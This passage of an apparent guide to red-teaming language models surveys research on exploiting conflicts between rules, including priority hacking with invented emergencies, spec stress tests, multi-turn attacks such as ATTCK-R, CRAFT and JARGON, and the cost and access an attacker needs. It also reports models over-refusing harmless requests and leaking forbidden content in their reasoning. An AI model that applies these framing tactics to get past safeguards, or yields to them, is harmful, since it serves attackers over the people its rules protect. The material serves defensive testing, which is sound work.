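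Mittal also found that rewording requests, for example by translating them or writing them in dialect, cut GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 67% to 23%. Some of that drop could be a scoring error, because the first check looked for 48 refusal phrases and might have counted a refusal in other words as compliance. Still, an attacker who relied on the model's own description of its rules would often have been wrong about what it would refuse. They also couldn't have applied that description to another model, because all four models stated the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories.

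### The priority graph

Tang and colleagues propose representing the priorities a model has learned as a priority graph. Each node is an instruction or value, and each edge shows which of two nodes the model favours in a given context.

Let A₁ and A₂ be two competing values and C the context, which includes the user, the earlier conversation, the time and any information from tools. The model's decision D follows a probability distribution p(D | A₁, A₂, C). Let M(D, A, C) measure how strongly the decision favours a value A in that context. If M(D, A₁, C) > M(D, A₂, C), the model ranks A₁ above A₂ in context C, written A₁ ≻ A₂.

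Tang and colleagues leave M open, so a tester has to choose a measure. For the library assistant, the tester could send each message 100 times and count how many replies reveal the neighbour's loans. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Context | Replies that withhold the loans | Replies that reveal them | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader asks for the loans and gives no reason | 99 | 1 | Privacy ≻ helpfulness |
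| The reader reports that the neighbour is missing on a hike, and that a borrowed trail guide would show where to search | 40 | 60 | Emergency ≻ privacy |
| The reader adds that rescuers have already found the neighbour | 95 | 5 | Privacy ≻ emergency |

The third row adds one fact to the second, and that fact reverses the edge between privacy and emergency, so a single fixed ranking cannot describe the assistant's behaviour.

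A tester should record the counts as well as the edges, because an edge shows only which value usually wins, and an attacker who can retry needs the other value to win only once. In the first row, the edge favours privacy, but one reply in 100 still reveals the loans.

The graph can also contain a cycle. Suppose staff have told the assistant to leave all emergencies to the front desk. In the same context, the assistant might favour the emergency over privacy, privacy over the staff instruction, and the staff instruction over the emergency. No rule would then outrank both of the others, and comparing the rules two at a time would not predict what happens when all three apply. A tester who finds an apparent cycle should check that all three comparisons used the same context. If the contexts differed, the edges may have reversed between them.

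#### Priority hacking

Priority hacking uses a false context to reverse an edge that protects safety. In the library example, the neighbour is safe at home and the reader is only curious, but the reader knows rule 4 and tells the story about the missing hiker. The assistant receives the same text that a worried friend might send, so if it would reveal the loans to the friend in 60 out of 100 replies, it would reveal them to the reader at the same rate.

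The attacker has lied about the situation but has not changed the assistant's priorities. That makes the weakness hard to train away, because an assistant taught to refuse every message of this kind would also refuse readers whose neighbours really were missing. The library might do better to remove the conflict, for instance by having the assistant pass the report to staff, who can check it and consult the record.

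Tang and colleagues illustrate the attack with a supposed journalist who wants help deceiving a company's employee to expose pollution, which sets justice against safety. They argue from the graph and this example. Because they ran no attack experiment, they do not estimate how often priority hacking works or whether it works better than ordinary rewording. They also do not measure any particular model's graph, so the cycles remain a theoretical possibility.

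### Stress-testing a specification

An attacker who plans to use a conflict between rules has to find one first. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts on a large scale to help improve specifications.

The researchers started with 3,307 values that others had identified in real conversations with Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write a user request for each pair, such that no answer could fully satisfy both values. They then created two more versions of each request, one clearly favouring each value. In one scenario, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

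Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers used the scale to score all 12 answers on both values. They defined disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores, taking whichever of the two values gave the larger figure:

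D = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2).

If six models scored 3 on a value and the other six scored 6, D would be about 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. In a varied subset of about 300,000 scenarios, at least two models differed significantly in over 220,000, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

#### Contradictions and gaps

Models from different companies might disagree because they follow different rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judge models read the specification and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. The researchers flagged an answer if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

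| Scenarios (1,000 sampled from each group) | At least one of five models flagged | All five models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The right-hand column is more informative about the specification. When five models give very different answers and the judges flag all of them, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules. Zhang and colleagues found contradictions of this kind in the rules when they read the flagged scenarios. OpenAI's specification directed models to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid enabling harm. For some requests with both a plausible research use and a risky one, refusing breaks the first rule and answering breaks the second.

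The specification also had gaps. When a user wanted to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, and some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed all these answers, so the specification gave no basis for preferring the more helpful ones.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the specification. If they are right, the disagreement is itself evidence that the rules are unclear.

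#### Why disagreement does not prove a jailbreak

In a jailbreak, a model gives a forbidden answer, but models can disagree without any of them doing so. They may choose different permitted answers, or one may refuse a harmless request. In one scenario, several larger models refused a routine question about the programming language Rust because it involved a feature called "unsafe", while smaller models answered it correctly. None of the scenarios had an attacker with a fixed forbidden goal who kept trying until the model complied.

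Agreement among the models doesn't prove they are safe either, since they might all give the same forbidden answer. The most dangerous requests are also under-represented in the data, because safety measures stopped the models that generated it from writing many of the scenarios about biological and chemical risks.

High disagreement is still a good reason to test further. If five versions of the library assistant gave five different replies to the story about the missing hiker, the tester should define the neighbour's loans as the forbidden output and measure how often variations of the story get the assistant to reveal them. An attacker could use disagreement in the same way, and public answers from several models would be enough to start.

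### Experience from earlier attempts: ATTCK-R

Some researchers use "knowledge" to mean experience of attacking. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) calls its attack "knowledge-aware" because the attacker keeps a library of tactics from its own earlier runs. The attacker has black-box access and does not receive the target's rules.

After each run, a language model reads the conversation and the judge's verdicts. If the run succeeded, the model looks for a pattern that helped and, if it is new, stores it with a name, a definition and an example. If the run failed, the model records what to avoid. The system also records which tactics suit which kinds of goal. When a conversation goes wrong, the attacker can return to a turn where the target was still cooperating and try a new plan from there.

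ATTCK-R is therefore a search attack with a memory. Its running notes on each conversation include what seems to have triggered a refusal, so it learns a little about the target's rules. It infers this from the target's behaviour and has no written rules to compare it with.

The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, and gave each the same safety instructions in its system prompt. They counted a request as a success if the judge found a severe violation within eight turns and three retries. On average, ATTCK-R succeeded on 70.6% of requests, compared with 60.8% for GALA, an earlier attack that also plans over many turns. The gap was smaller against GPT-5.5, at 61% versus 55% on one test set and 60% versus 58% on another. Of the three components the researchers added, the library of tactics raised the success rate most.

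An attack counted as successful if the judge found a severe violation at any turn, so the judge's false positives could accumulate over turns and retries. The same judge also guided the attack, so the attacker was in effect learning to satisfy the judge. Both problems make the 70.6% figure less reliable than the comparison with GALA, in which the same judge scored both methods.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found that a ready-made database of strategies helped a weaker attacker model much more than a stronger one. A stronger model may already know the strategies or work them out quickly. Access to a model's written rules might also help a strong attacker less, if it can infer the rules from a few replies, but the paper's prompt injection experiments did not test that.

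### How much the rules help an attacker

The most direct test would compare two identical attackers with the same target, goals and budget, only one of which is given the rules. No published experiment appears to have done this with a safety-trained model and its specification.

The closest evidence comes from Nakash and colleagues, whose attack, CRAFT, divides the work among several language models. One selects the passages of the airline's policy that bear on the attacker's request. Others use those passages to plan a false premise and choose which facts to omit, and another conducts the conversation. The researchers removed components in turn and ran each version four times on 20 airline tasks, with GPT-4o as both the attacker and the agent.

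| Version of the attacker | Share of attempts that succeeded | Share of tasks that succeeded at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70% | 85% |
| Without the component that reads the policy | 55% | 75% |
| Without the two planning components | 50% | 70% |
| A plain user with no plan and no policy | 42.5% | 60% |

Without the policy reader, the success rate per attempt fell by 15 percentage points. The attacker's planning components normally work from the passages the reader selects, so removing it also disrupted the rest of the attack, which may explain some of the drop. After four attempts, the totals were 17 tasks against 15, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion.

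Reading the rules seems to help an attacker little without a plan. In the third row, an attacker that kept the policy reader but lost both planning components did only 7.5 points better than the plain user. This fits priority hacking, in which the attacker has to turn a rule into a believable situation.

The experiment also differs from an attack on a model's specification because the rules were an airline's business policy, which the agent received in its instructions. The attacker's position was therefore closer to that of someone with a leaked system prompt. Nakash and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the whole policy, and they left partial or inferred knowledge to future work.

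*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) found that knowing the correct names of the user and the model raised the success of prompt injection by 4.1%, while wrong guesses slightly reduced it. Knowing names is different from knowing rules, but an attacker who relied on an outdated specification might similarly do worse than one who had none.

Withholding a public specification from an attacker model is also difficult. The document may have been in the model's pretraining data, so the uninformed arm might not be uninformed. Researchers could avoid this by writing a new specification, as for the library assistant, and training or instructing the target model to follow it.

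### Should developers publish their rules?

The stress test by Zhang and colleagues is an argument for publishing a model's rules. They chose OpenAI's specification for the compliance check because it was the only detailed one that was public at the time. Outsiders could not have found its contradictions without reading it. Publishing the rules also makes a model more predictable. If the library publishes rule 2, readers know that the assistant should keep their loans private and can complain when it does not.

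Keeping rules secret may also achieve little, since attackers can extract system prompts and infer rules from refusals. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) compares the question of whether to keep them secret with the old dispute over open-source software. Publishing code let more people find flaws and got them fixed faster, though critics had feared it would help attackers. The paper recommends publishing an AI system's design, evaluation methods and general hazards, but sharing attack prompts, filter thresholds and ways to bypass safeguards only through trusted channels.

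In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) dispute the comparison with software. A programmer can read code to find and replace a faulty line, but a model's weights have no such readable connection to its behaviour, and quick repairs such as extra safety training are not robust. Zingg and colleagues conclude from earlier research that greater transparency probably makes attacks more successful or reduces the resources they need, and that for language models the balance currently favours the attacker.

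Their argument is strongest for models with open weights. An attacker who has downloaded a vulnerable model can keep using it after the developer releases a better one, and nobody can monitor the private copy. A developer who publishes only a specification can still withdraw the vulnerable version, watch for misuse and ban accounts. But the model is still hard to repair. OpenAI could rewrite two contradictory rules in an afternoon, while changing what its models do would take further training, and attackers could read the rules in the meantime.

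There is also a theoretical case against disclosure. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, used game theory to study attackers who prepare inputs on a substitute model before sending them to the real one. They found that letting attackers know whether the target has a defence can sometimes be enough to weaken its security. This result concerns a defence rather than a set of rules, but it shows that a disclosure can matter even without technical detail.

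Outsiders have used a published specification to find faults, which is direct evidence that publishing one helps. Publishing could plausibly help attackers too, but the evidence for that is less direct. It comes from cases involving open weights or knowledge of defences, and from one small test with an airline's policy. On present evidence, a developer has good reason to publish the rules and keep operational details private. The library could post its four rules on its website without announcing that three refusals trigger a review. Its tester should still include an attacker who has guessed the threshold and stops after two refusals.

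## Which conflicts between rules to test

Neither an attacker who stops after two refusals nor a tester with a limited budget can try every pair of rules. The library's four rules make six pairs, but n rules make n(n − 1)/2, so a specification with 100 rules has 4,950. Each pair can also conflict in many situations. Researchers have sorted these conflicts into types, so a tester can sample from each type.

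### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Much of this work goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where a model's safety training conflicts with its training to do something else, such as follow instructions, and the model does that instead. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model understands an input that its safety training did not cover, so it answers a request that it would otherwise refuse.

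Suppose a reader tells the library assistant to reply only with book titles. If the assistant lists the neighbour's loans because a refusal would break the format, the failure comes from competing objectives. If it protects the loans in English but reveals them when the reader writes in a rare dialect, its safety training has failed to generalise.

Wei and colleagues attacked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 through black-box access. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and another 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the developers' tests. One attack told the model not to use the phrases that refusals normally contain, and GPT-4 gave forbidden answers. To check their explanation, the researchers reversed those instructions, and GPT-4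 gave no forbidden answers.

They also argued that larger models would not solve either problem. Making a model larger leaves the conflict between its training objectives in place. It also lets the model understand more kinds of input, which makes the mismatch worse unless safety training covers them too.

Mismatched generalisation is not a rule conflict. When the assistant reveals loans in the rare dialect, its privacy rule is clear and no other rule opposes it. Competing objectives overlap with rule conflicts but cover more, because Wei and colleagues include the pretraining objective of predicting likely text. Although no specification requires it, a model that has begun a cooperative answer tends to continue it, because refusals rarely follow such openings in its training text. Testers should keep encodings and rare languages in a separate set of tests, because a failure there calls for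 wider safety training, while a failure under a rule conflict may mean that the rules need rewriting.

### A working list of conflicts

Five types of conflict cover most of those in the published taxonomies. For each type, the tester should change one feature of the conflict at a time and also send the same request without the conflict as a control.

The tests should be concrete requests rather than questions about general priorities. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a values questionnaire with their choices in specific conflicts. In the conflicts, the models generally gave less priority to abstract values about society and more to practical and personal ones. Someone testing a chat assistant should also let it reply in its own words. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect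 Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites earlier work in which priorities shifted when a test moved from multiple choice to open-ended responses.

#### Helpfulness against harmlessness

In this conflict, doing what the user asks would help the user but could harm somebody. For example, a reader who wants to buy a neighbour a book as a birthday present asks what the neighbour has already borrowed. The purpose is kind, but the answer would expose the neighbour's private records.

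A tester should vary the severity of the harm, the reason given and the kind of help requested. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) measured some of these effects by rewriting requests and sending them to eight models. When the researchers changed requests for help into questions about whether the act was acceptable, refusals rose from 52% to 88%. Changing the stated goal from misleading people to improving a document lowered refusals only from 44.2% to 41%, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The larger effect is harder to interpret, because a model can be counted as refusing a question about acceptability when it only expresses disapproval. Still, it suggests that a tester who varies only the reason given could miss a more important feature of the request.

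#### Honesty against privacy or harm prevention

A rule requiring honesty conflicts with a rule against disclosure when a truthful answer would reveal something private or dangerous. For example, a library user asks whether a particular neighbour has borrowed the book they are waiting for. If the neighbour has, the model would reveal the loan by saying "yes" and lie by saying "no".

The assistant can usually satisfy both rules by declining to answer, unless declining gives the answer away, so many of these conflicts are only apparent. If the assistant says "no" whenever the neighbour doesn't have the book and declines whenever they do, readers will soon learn what a refusal means. A tester should ask the same question in cases where the true answer is yes and cases where it is no, and check whether the replies differ. They should record lies separately, because a false "no" breaks the honesty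 rule but isn't a jailbreak, since it protects the loan record.

#### Instructions of different authority

Two instructions can conflict when they come from sources with different authority. The library's staff might tell the assistant to recommend only books on the shelves, while a reader might ask for suggestions from the closed archive. Tang and colleagues say the system prompt typically has the most authority, followed by the user and then any text the model retrieves. They also describe conflicts between instructions from the same user. For example, someone might ask for a summary of their emails without any names, then ask who sent one of them. The model has to work out whether the second request cancels the first.

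The tester should vary where each of the two conflicting instructions appears, how far apart they are, and how the system prompt describes the order of authority. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) provides three kinds of wording to compare. A vague version tells the model to follow the highest-priority instruction, an explicit version names the order, and the last adds a fallback, such as asking for clarification, for conflicts the model cannot resolve. In that paper, system prompts changed how readily models refused more than how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. The tester should therefore try any new wording on harmless requests too, because a general increase in refusals could otherwise look like better judgement.

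#### Claimed emergencies and moral dilemmas

In both claimed emergencies and moral dilemmas, refusing itself appears to cause harm. A claimed emergency depends on a fact that somebody could check, such as whether a neighbour really is missing on a hike, whereas a moral dilemma remains even when everyone agrees on the facts, because every option has a serious downside.

Some apparent conflicts between rules can be resolved without breaking either rule. For example, a reader says they have found arsenic in an old library book's binding and asks who borrowed it last, to warn them. The assistant could protect both the borrower's health and their privacy by asking staff to pass on the warning. A tester should vary whether such an alternative exists, along with the urgency, the number of people at risk and whether anything in the conversation supports the reader's claim.

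In *Moral Combat*, Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy (2026) found that presenting harmful requests as morally justified often worked on the first try against five open and proprietary models, and more often with repeated tries.

Tang and colleagues point out that philosophers have not agreed on how to resolve true dilemmas. They leave open whether a model should refuse, present several views or let users choose its priorities. A tester needs a rule from the developer before marking any of these responses as a failure.

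#### Legitimate professional contexts for dual-use knowledge

Dual-use knowledge serves both legitimate work and misuse. Suppose the library adds a rule against helping people steal books. A curator training staff might ask how thieves remove maps from old atlases, and would need the same information a thief would want.

Refusing everyone also denies help to people with legitimate requests. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) surveyed 95 people, and 66.3% reported that a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. The figure relies on people's own view of their requests, so it isn't an error rate for any model. In one example from the survey, a person asked about common gaslighting tactics to find out whether someone was manipulating them.

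A tester should vary the amount of professional detail, whether the profession matches the request, and how specific the requested information is. An explanation of why atlases are vulnerable may be acceptable when step-by-step instructions are not.

### Where the taxonomies disagree

Tang and colleagues divide conflicts into five types:

- **Instruction conflicts** are contradictions between explicit commands, like the two requests about the emails.
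- **Information conflicts** arise when the model's training disagrees with an outside source. A model may have learned the name of a former prime minister while a news article names the current one.
- **Ethics dilemmas** set moral frameworks against each other, as in the trolley problem, where saving five people means causing the death of one.
- **Value dilemmas** involve two or more desirable values. In one example, an AI that monitors a laboratory has to choose between reporting falsified drug data and protecting sick children who depend on the drug.
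- **Preference dilemmas** come from differences in taste, such as which of two poems is better.

Information conflicts matter mainly for indirect attacks, and preference dilemmas rarely involve a forbidden answer, so neither type has its own entry in the working list.

Two other works classify conflicts differently. *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates "internal conflicts" between the aims of a model's training from dilemmas that a user constructs. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) treats most cases as conflicts between the norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

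| Working list | Tang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Millière |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness against harmlessness | Instruction conflict or value dilemma | Internal conflict | Conflict between norms |
| Honesty against privacy or harm prevention | Value dilemma | Internal conflict | Conflict between norms |
| Instructions of different authority | Instruction conflict | No separate type | No separate type |
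| Claimed emergencies and moral dilemmas | Ethics or value dilemma | Dilemma | Helpfulness against harmlessness |
| Professional contexts | Value dilemma | No separate type | Helpfulness against harmlessness |

Researchers also disagree about which attacks exploit a conflict at all. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps Wei and colleagues' two categories, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and adds two more: weak robustness to small changes in the input, and mixed attacks. It classes prefilling the model's answer as mismatched generalisation, whereas Wei and colleagues put a closely related attack, asking the model to begin its answer in a certain way, under competing objectives. It also puts attacks that give the model a new persona under competing objectives. Millière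 gives these attacks their own category, but notes that many attacks combine several strategies.

Counts of "competing objectives" attacks in different papers are therefore not comparable. Testers should record what each test changed as well as its label.

None of these lists shows which conflicts a particular model handles badly. In their stress test, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models consistently favoured ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. A tester could use those preferences to decide where to start, but the researchers did not measure whether such preferences make a model easier to jailbreak.

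### Do conflicts cause jailbreaks?

Liu and colleagues tested whether adding a conflict to a harmful request makes a model more likely to answer it. They used reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and mainly targeted QwQ-32B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B and DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers took 1,333 harmful requests from five standard test sets. They sent each request in a single message, either alone or with a conflict, which they stated directly and did not wrap in a story. The four internal conflicts were helpfulness against harmlessness, honesty against privacy, simplicity against completeness, and machine-like detachment against human-like warmth. The four dilemmas worked as follows:

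- **Duress:** refusing would put someone in immediate danger.
- **Agent-centred:** the model itself would gain by complying and lose by refusing.
- **Sacrificial:** harming one person would protect many.
- **Social:** the answer would benefit society at the expense of individual rights.

Llama Guard 3, a safeguard model, classified the responses. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful response when the message contained no conflict, all four internal conflicts, or all four dilemmas.

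| Model and requests | No conflict | Internal conflicts | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AdvBench only (520 requests) | 4% | 49% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B, all five test sets | 8% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B, all five test sets | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 50 requests from HarmfulQ | 0% | 12% | 18% |
| STAR1-8B, all five test sets | 0.07% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| STAR1-1.5B, all five test sets | 2% | 3% | 1.3% |
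| RealSafe-R1-1.5B, all five test sets | 0.07% | 1% | 0.15% |

Conflicts had by far the largest effect on QwQ-32B. Even without a conflict, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B answered more than a third of the requests, and conflicts added only 6 to 13 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1, the percentages represent six and nine successes out of 50. The last three models had received extra safety training, and the conflicts barely affected them.

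The messages also told the model how to format its reasoning and answer, which alone might have caused the failures. As a control, Liu and colleagues kept the format and removed the conflict. QwQ-32B then responded harmfully to between 1.5% and 19% of requests, depending on the test set. The average over all 1,333 requests was about 8%, almost the same as for the plain requests, so the format alone explains very little of the rise to 41%.

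The control does not rule out every other explanation. The internal-conflict messages named two competing aims and told the model which to favour, such as helpfulness over harmlessness. Some of the effect may come from that instruction rather than the conflict. When the researchers tested each conflict separately on QwQ-32B, the one between simplicity and completeness produced harmful responses in 43% of attempts, even though choosing between a short answer and a full one has no obvious moral weight. When they removed a separate instruction to ignore earlier instructions on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B, internal conflicts changed the success rate by between −4 and +8 points across the five test sets, while dilemmas still raised it on all of them. The evidence that the conflict itself matters is therefore stronger for dilemmas than for internal conflicts.

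When conflicts were tested one at a time, helpfulness against harmlessness and the sacrificial dilemma each succeeded in 48% of attempts, duress in 33%, and detachment against warmth in 32%. Combining all eight conflicts succeeded in 46%. A tester would learn more from testing conflicts separately than from combining them all in one message.

Llama Guard 3 can mislabel borderline responses, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and no person checked the full results. A second automatic judge gave similar results for DeepSeek-R1, a rise from 2% to 19% when all the conflicts were present, but the researchers used it only on that model and one test set. Forbidden content also sometimes appeared in a model's visible reasoning when its final answer was a refusal, so a product that hides the reasoning might expose less. The researchers ran the models without a provider's safeguard classifiers.

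### Professional and safety-research contexts

Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Gray Zone*, examined professional contexts in more detail, first by placing harmful questions on eight topics in conversations about real research papers. A paper from one field generally loosened the model's refusals on related topics. A virology paper, for example, had more effect on a question about viruses than on most other questions. A paper about jailbreaking loosened refusals on all eight topics. The researchers suggest that models have learned to associate safety research with open discussion of every kind of harm.

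They then built an automated attack, JARGON, around safety-research contexts and tried it on 100 harmful requests. It succeeded on 93% of them against GPT-5.2 and on 100% against six other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The best of five earlier attacks averaged 70% across the same models.

Some of that success came from search. JARGON held up to six conversations per request, sent several variants of each attacking message, and kept the most harmful reply. Without the variants, its success rate against GPT-5.2 fell from 93% to 54%, though it stayed at 100% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge, also a language model, read extracts from the conversation, and Hung and colleagues warn that an extract may look more harmful out of context.

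A simple claim to be a professional may have the opposite effect. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found that adding an unverifiable claim of authority to harmless prompts made four small open models refuse more often. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. The study used different models and harmless requests, so the result does not contradict JARGON. Still, a test with one line about the user's job does little to predict how a model will respond to a detailed professional conversation. The library's tester should try both and include real curators' questions among the requests.

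Testing those legitimate questions matters even more after a repair, because the repair can make a model refuse them. Hung and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open model, a safeguard that advised it to discuss the academic material but withhold harmful details, and JARGON's success rate fell from 100% to 61%. The same safeguard made Llama 3 8B refuse every request, harmful or not. Training the models to respond in the recommended way avoided the need for a separate safeguard, but JARGON still succeeded on 66% of requests to Qwen3-8B and 74% to Llama 3 8B.

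### Is alignment shallow?

Millière offers a deeper explanation for these failures, based on how people handle conflicting duties. People can often resolve such conflicts by deliberating. In an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, someone who has promised to be somewhere comes across a serious accident that they could prevent. The promise still matters, but on reflection the duty to prevent harm outweighs it. Fraudsters exploit the same kinds of conflict, such as one between the duty to help a colleague and the duty to protect a password. Millière notes that they succeed more often when the victim is hurried or stressed and doesn't stop to think.

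On this account, ordinary safety training gives a model tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain inputs, but no ability to weigh them against each other. When two tendencies conflict, the wording of the request determines which is stronger. Developers can train the model to resist each known attack, but this won't prepare it for a new conflict. Millière calls such alignment shallow and lists four things that real deliberation would require:

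1. The model reliably detects conflicts, including unfamiliar ones.
2. It judges how relevant and how strong each norm is in the situation.
3. It resolves the conflict by weighing the norms on principle.
4. It acts on the result.

Reasoning models seem well placed to do this, but Millière found that DeepSeek-R1 often fell short of the fourth requirement. In some conversations its reasoning mentioned a safety concern, but it still gave the harmful answer. In others it revealed the forbidden information in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the failure occurs. Millière is more hopeful about "deliberative alignment", OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. The method reduced harmful answers and unnecessary refusals in o1, although the most effective jailbreaks in one benchmark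 still succeeded in 28% of attempts.

The safety-strengthened models in Liu and colleagues' experiment are evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Further safety training kept their harmful responses at 3% or less, even with conflicts that worked on other models. But the attackers did not adapt their messages to these models, and the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Their resistance also doesn't prove that they deliberated. Every request in the experiment was harmful, so a model that refused anything resembling a harmful request would also have done well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra safety may reduce performance on other tasks.

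The JARGON results are closer to what Millière would predict, since models much newer than DeepSeek-R1 still failed. But Hung and colleagues did not compare the same models with and without reasoning, so their experiment cannot show whether reasoning helped. Some of the failures also have a simpler explanation, which is that a model cannot tell honest users from attackers who send the same message, however long it deliberates.

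Tang and colleagues propose that the model handle false contexts by checking the user's claims against trusted outside sources and returning to its default priorities if the claims are false. They have not tested this. It could expose a false story about a missing hiker, but it would work less well for their example of the journalist investigating secret pollution. The model is supposed to become suspicious when it finds no public reports, but a real investigation into a secret might not have any either.

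Attackers can exploit a model's moral reasoning. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Chua, Thai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that draws a model into an ethical dilemma over several turns and then relies on the position the model has taken. The attack often succeeded against most of the models tested. Inside two small open models, signs that the request was harmful appeared in the early layers and weakened in the middle ones. This fits Millière's point that a model can detect a problem without acting on it, but it also suggests that more ethical reasoning won't necessarily make a model safer. Chua and colleagues instead train models to discuss the ethics of a harmful request without giving practical help.

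Millière argues that humans resist these attacks much better than models do, but he cites no experiment that tested both on the same conflicts. The existing results support only the narrower conclusion that many models' refusals depend heavily on how a user frames a conflict, and that the ability to reason has not reliably fixed this.

A tester can look for deliberation with pairs of requests that need different answers. Suppose the library's rules let the assistant release a loan record in an emergency, but only after staff have confirmed the emergency. The tester tells the story of the missing hiker twice, once with confirmation from staff in the system prompt and once with only the reader's word. An assistant that refuses both times protects the record but fails to help in a real emergency, and one that releases the record both times can be fooled by an invented story. If the assistant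 releases the record only with confirmation, the tester should try again with a different story and wording, because the assistant may have learned only that one case.

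## How to set the attacker's access and estimate the cost

A reader who types the story of the missing hiker into the library's chat window spends a few minutes on each version and risks losing their library card. With API access to the same model, the reader could use a script to send thousands of versions overnight. With a copy of the model's weights, they could test the versions at home, where the library wouldn't see them. More access can reduce the effort each try takes or raise its chance of success, and it can leave the provider with fewer ways to notice and intervene.

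### A consumer app

In a consumer app, an attacker sees little besides text replies. The app's operator writes the system prompt, sets the message limits and can change the model or its safeguard classifiers at any time. Every message comes from an account that the provider can suspend. An attack mainly takes time. At two minutes a message, 100 tries take over three hours.

Most published attacks use programming interfaces, so figures for apps alone are scarce. The closest evidence comes from a public bug bounty for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which paid outsiders for finding flaws. SC Media reported in June 2026 that participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two task-specific ones, both for fairly simple tasks that also have legitimate uses.

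That works out to 500 hours per jailbreak, or $10,000 if an hour of the attacker's time is worth $20. A skilled attacker might need far fewer hours, because the total includes the time of participants who found nothing. But participants averaged 100 attempts an hour, which suggests that some used software. Someone who typed every message into an app would probably need longer.

### A programming interface

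An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to the model, so a try takes seconds instead of minutes. The customer usually writes the system prompt too, so an attacker with API access can give the model instructions with more authority than a user's message. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a report on the model's tests), Anthropic found the model slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts than Sonnet 4.6, although it resisted misuse better overall.

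An attacker can estimate the cost of each try in advance. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. A try with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost 0.6 cents on Sonnet 5 and 3 cents on Fable 5.1, so 10,000 tries would cost $60 on Sonnet 5 and $300 on Fable 5.1. The actual bill would be higher, because customers also pay for the tokens a model uses to reason.

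JARGON, the automated attack by Hung and colleagues, needed only the ability to send and receive text.

The provider can still see a great deal. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of models that companies offer as cloud services, describes a gateway that identifies each caller, limits the rate of requests, enforces content policies and bills for use. The provider can cut off a customer at the gateway. How far back it can investigate depends on how long it keeps the data. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 unless it authorises an exception. It also adds a watermark to Fable 5.1's text, which could help show where a harmful answer came from.

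Resellers relay requests from many users, who may look like a single customer to the provider. A threat model should state whether the attacker can buy access through a reseller.

An API can also give an attacker more information than an app does. When Claude Opus 4.8 or a later model refuses a request, the API can return a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a written explanation. Developers need this information to handle different refusals correctly, but it would also help an attacker work out what triggered a refusal.

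### Token probabilities, sampling controls and prefilling

Some APIs return token probabilities, which Nasr and colleagues treat as a separate level of access, between having the weights and seeing only text.

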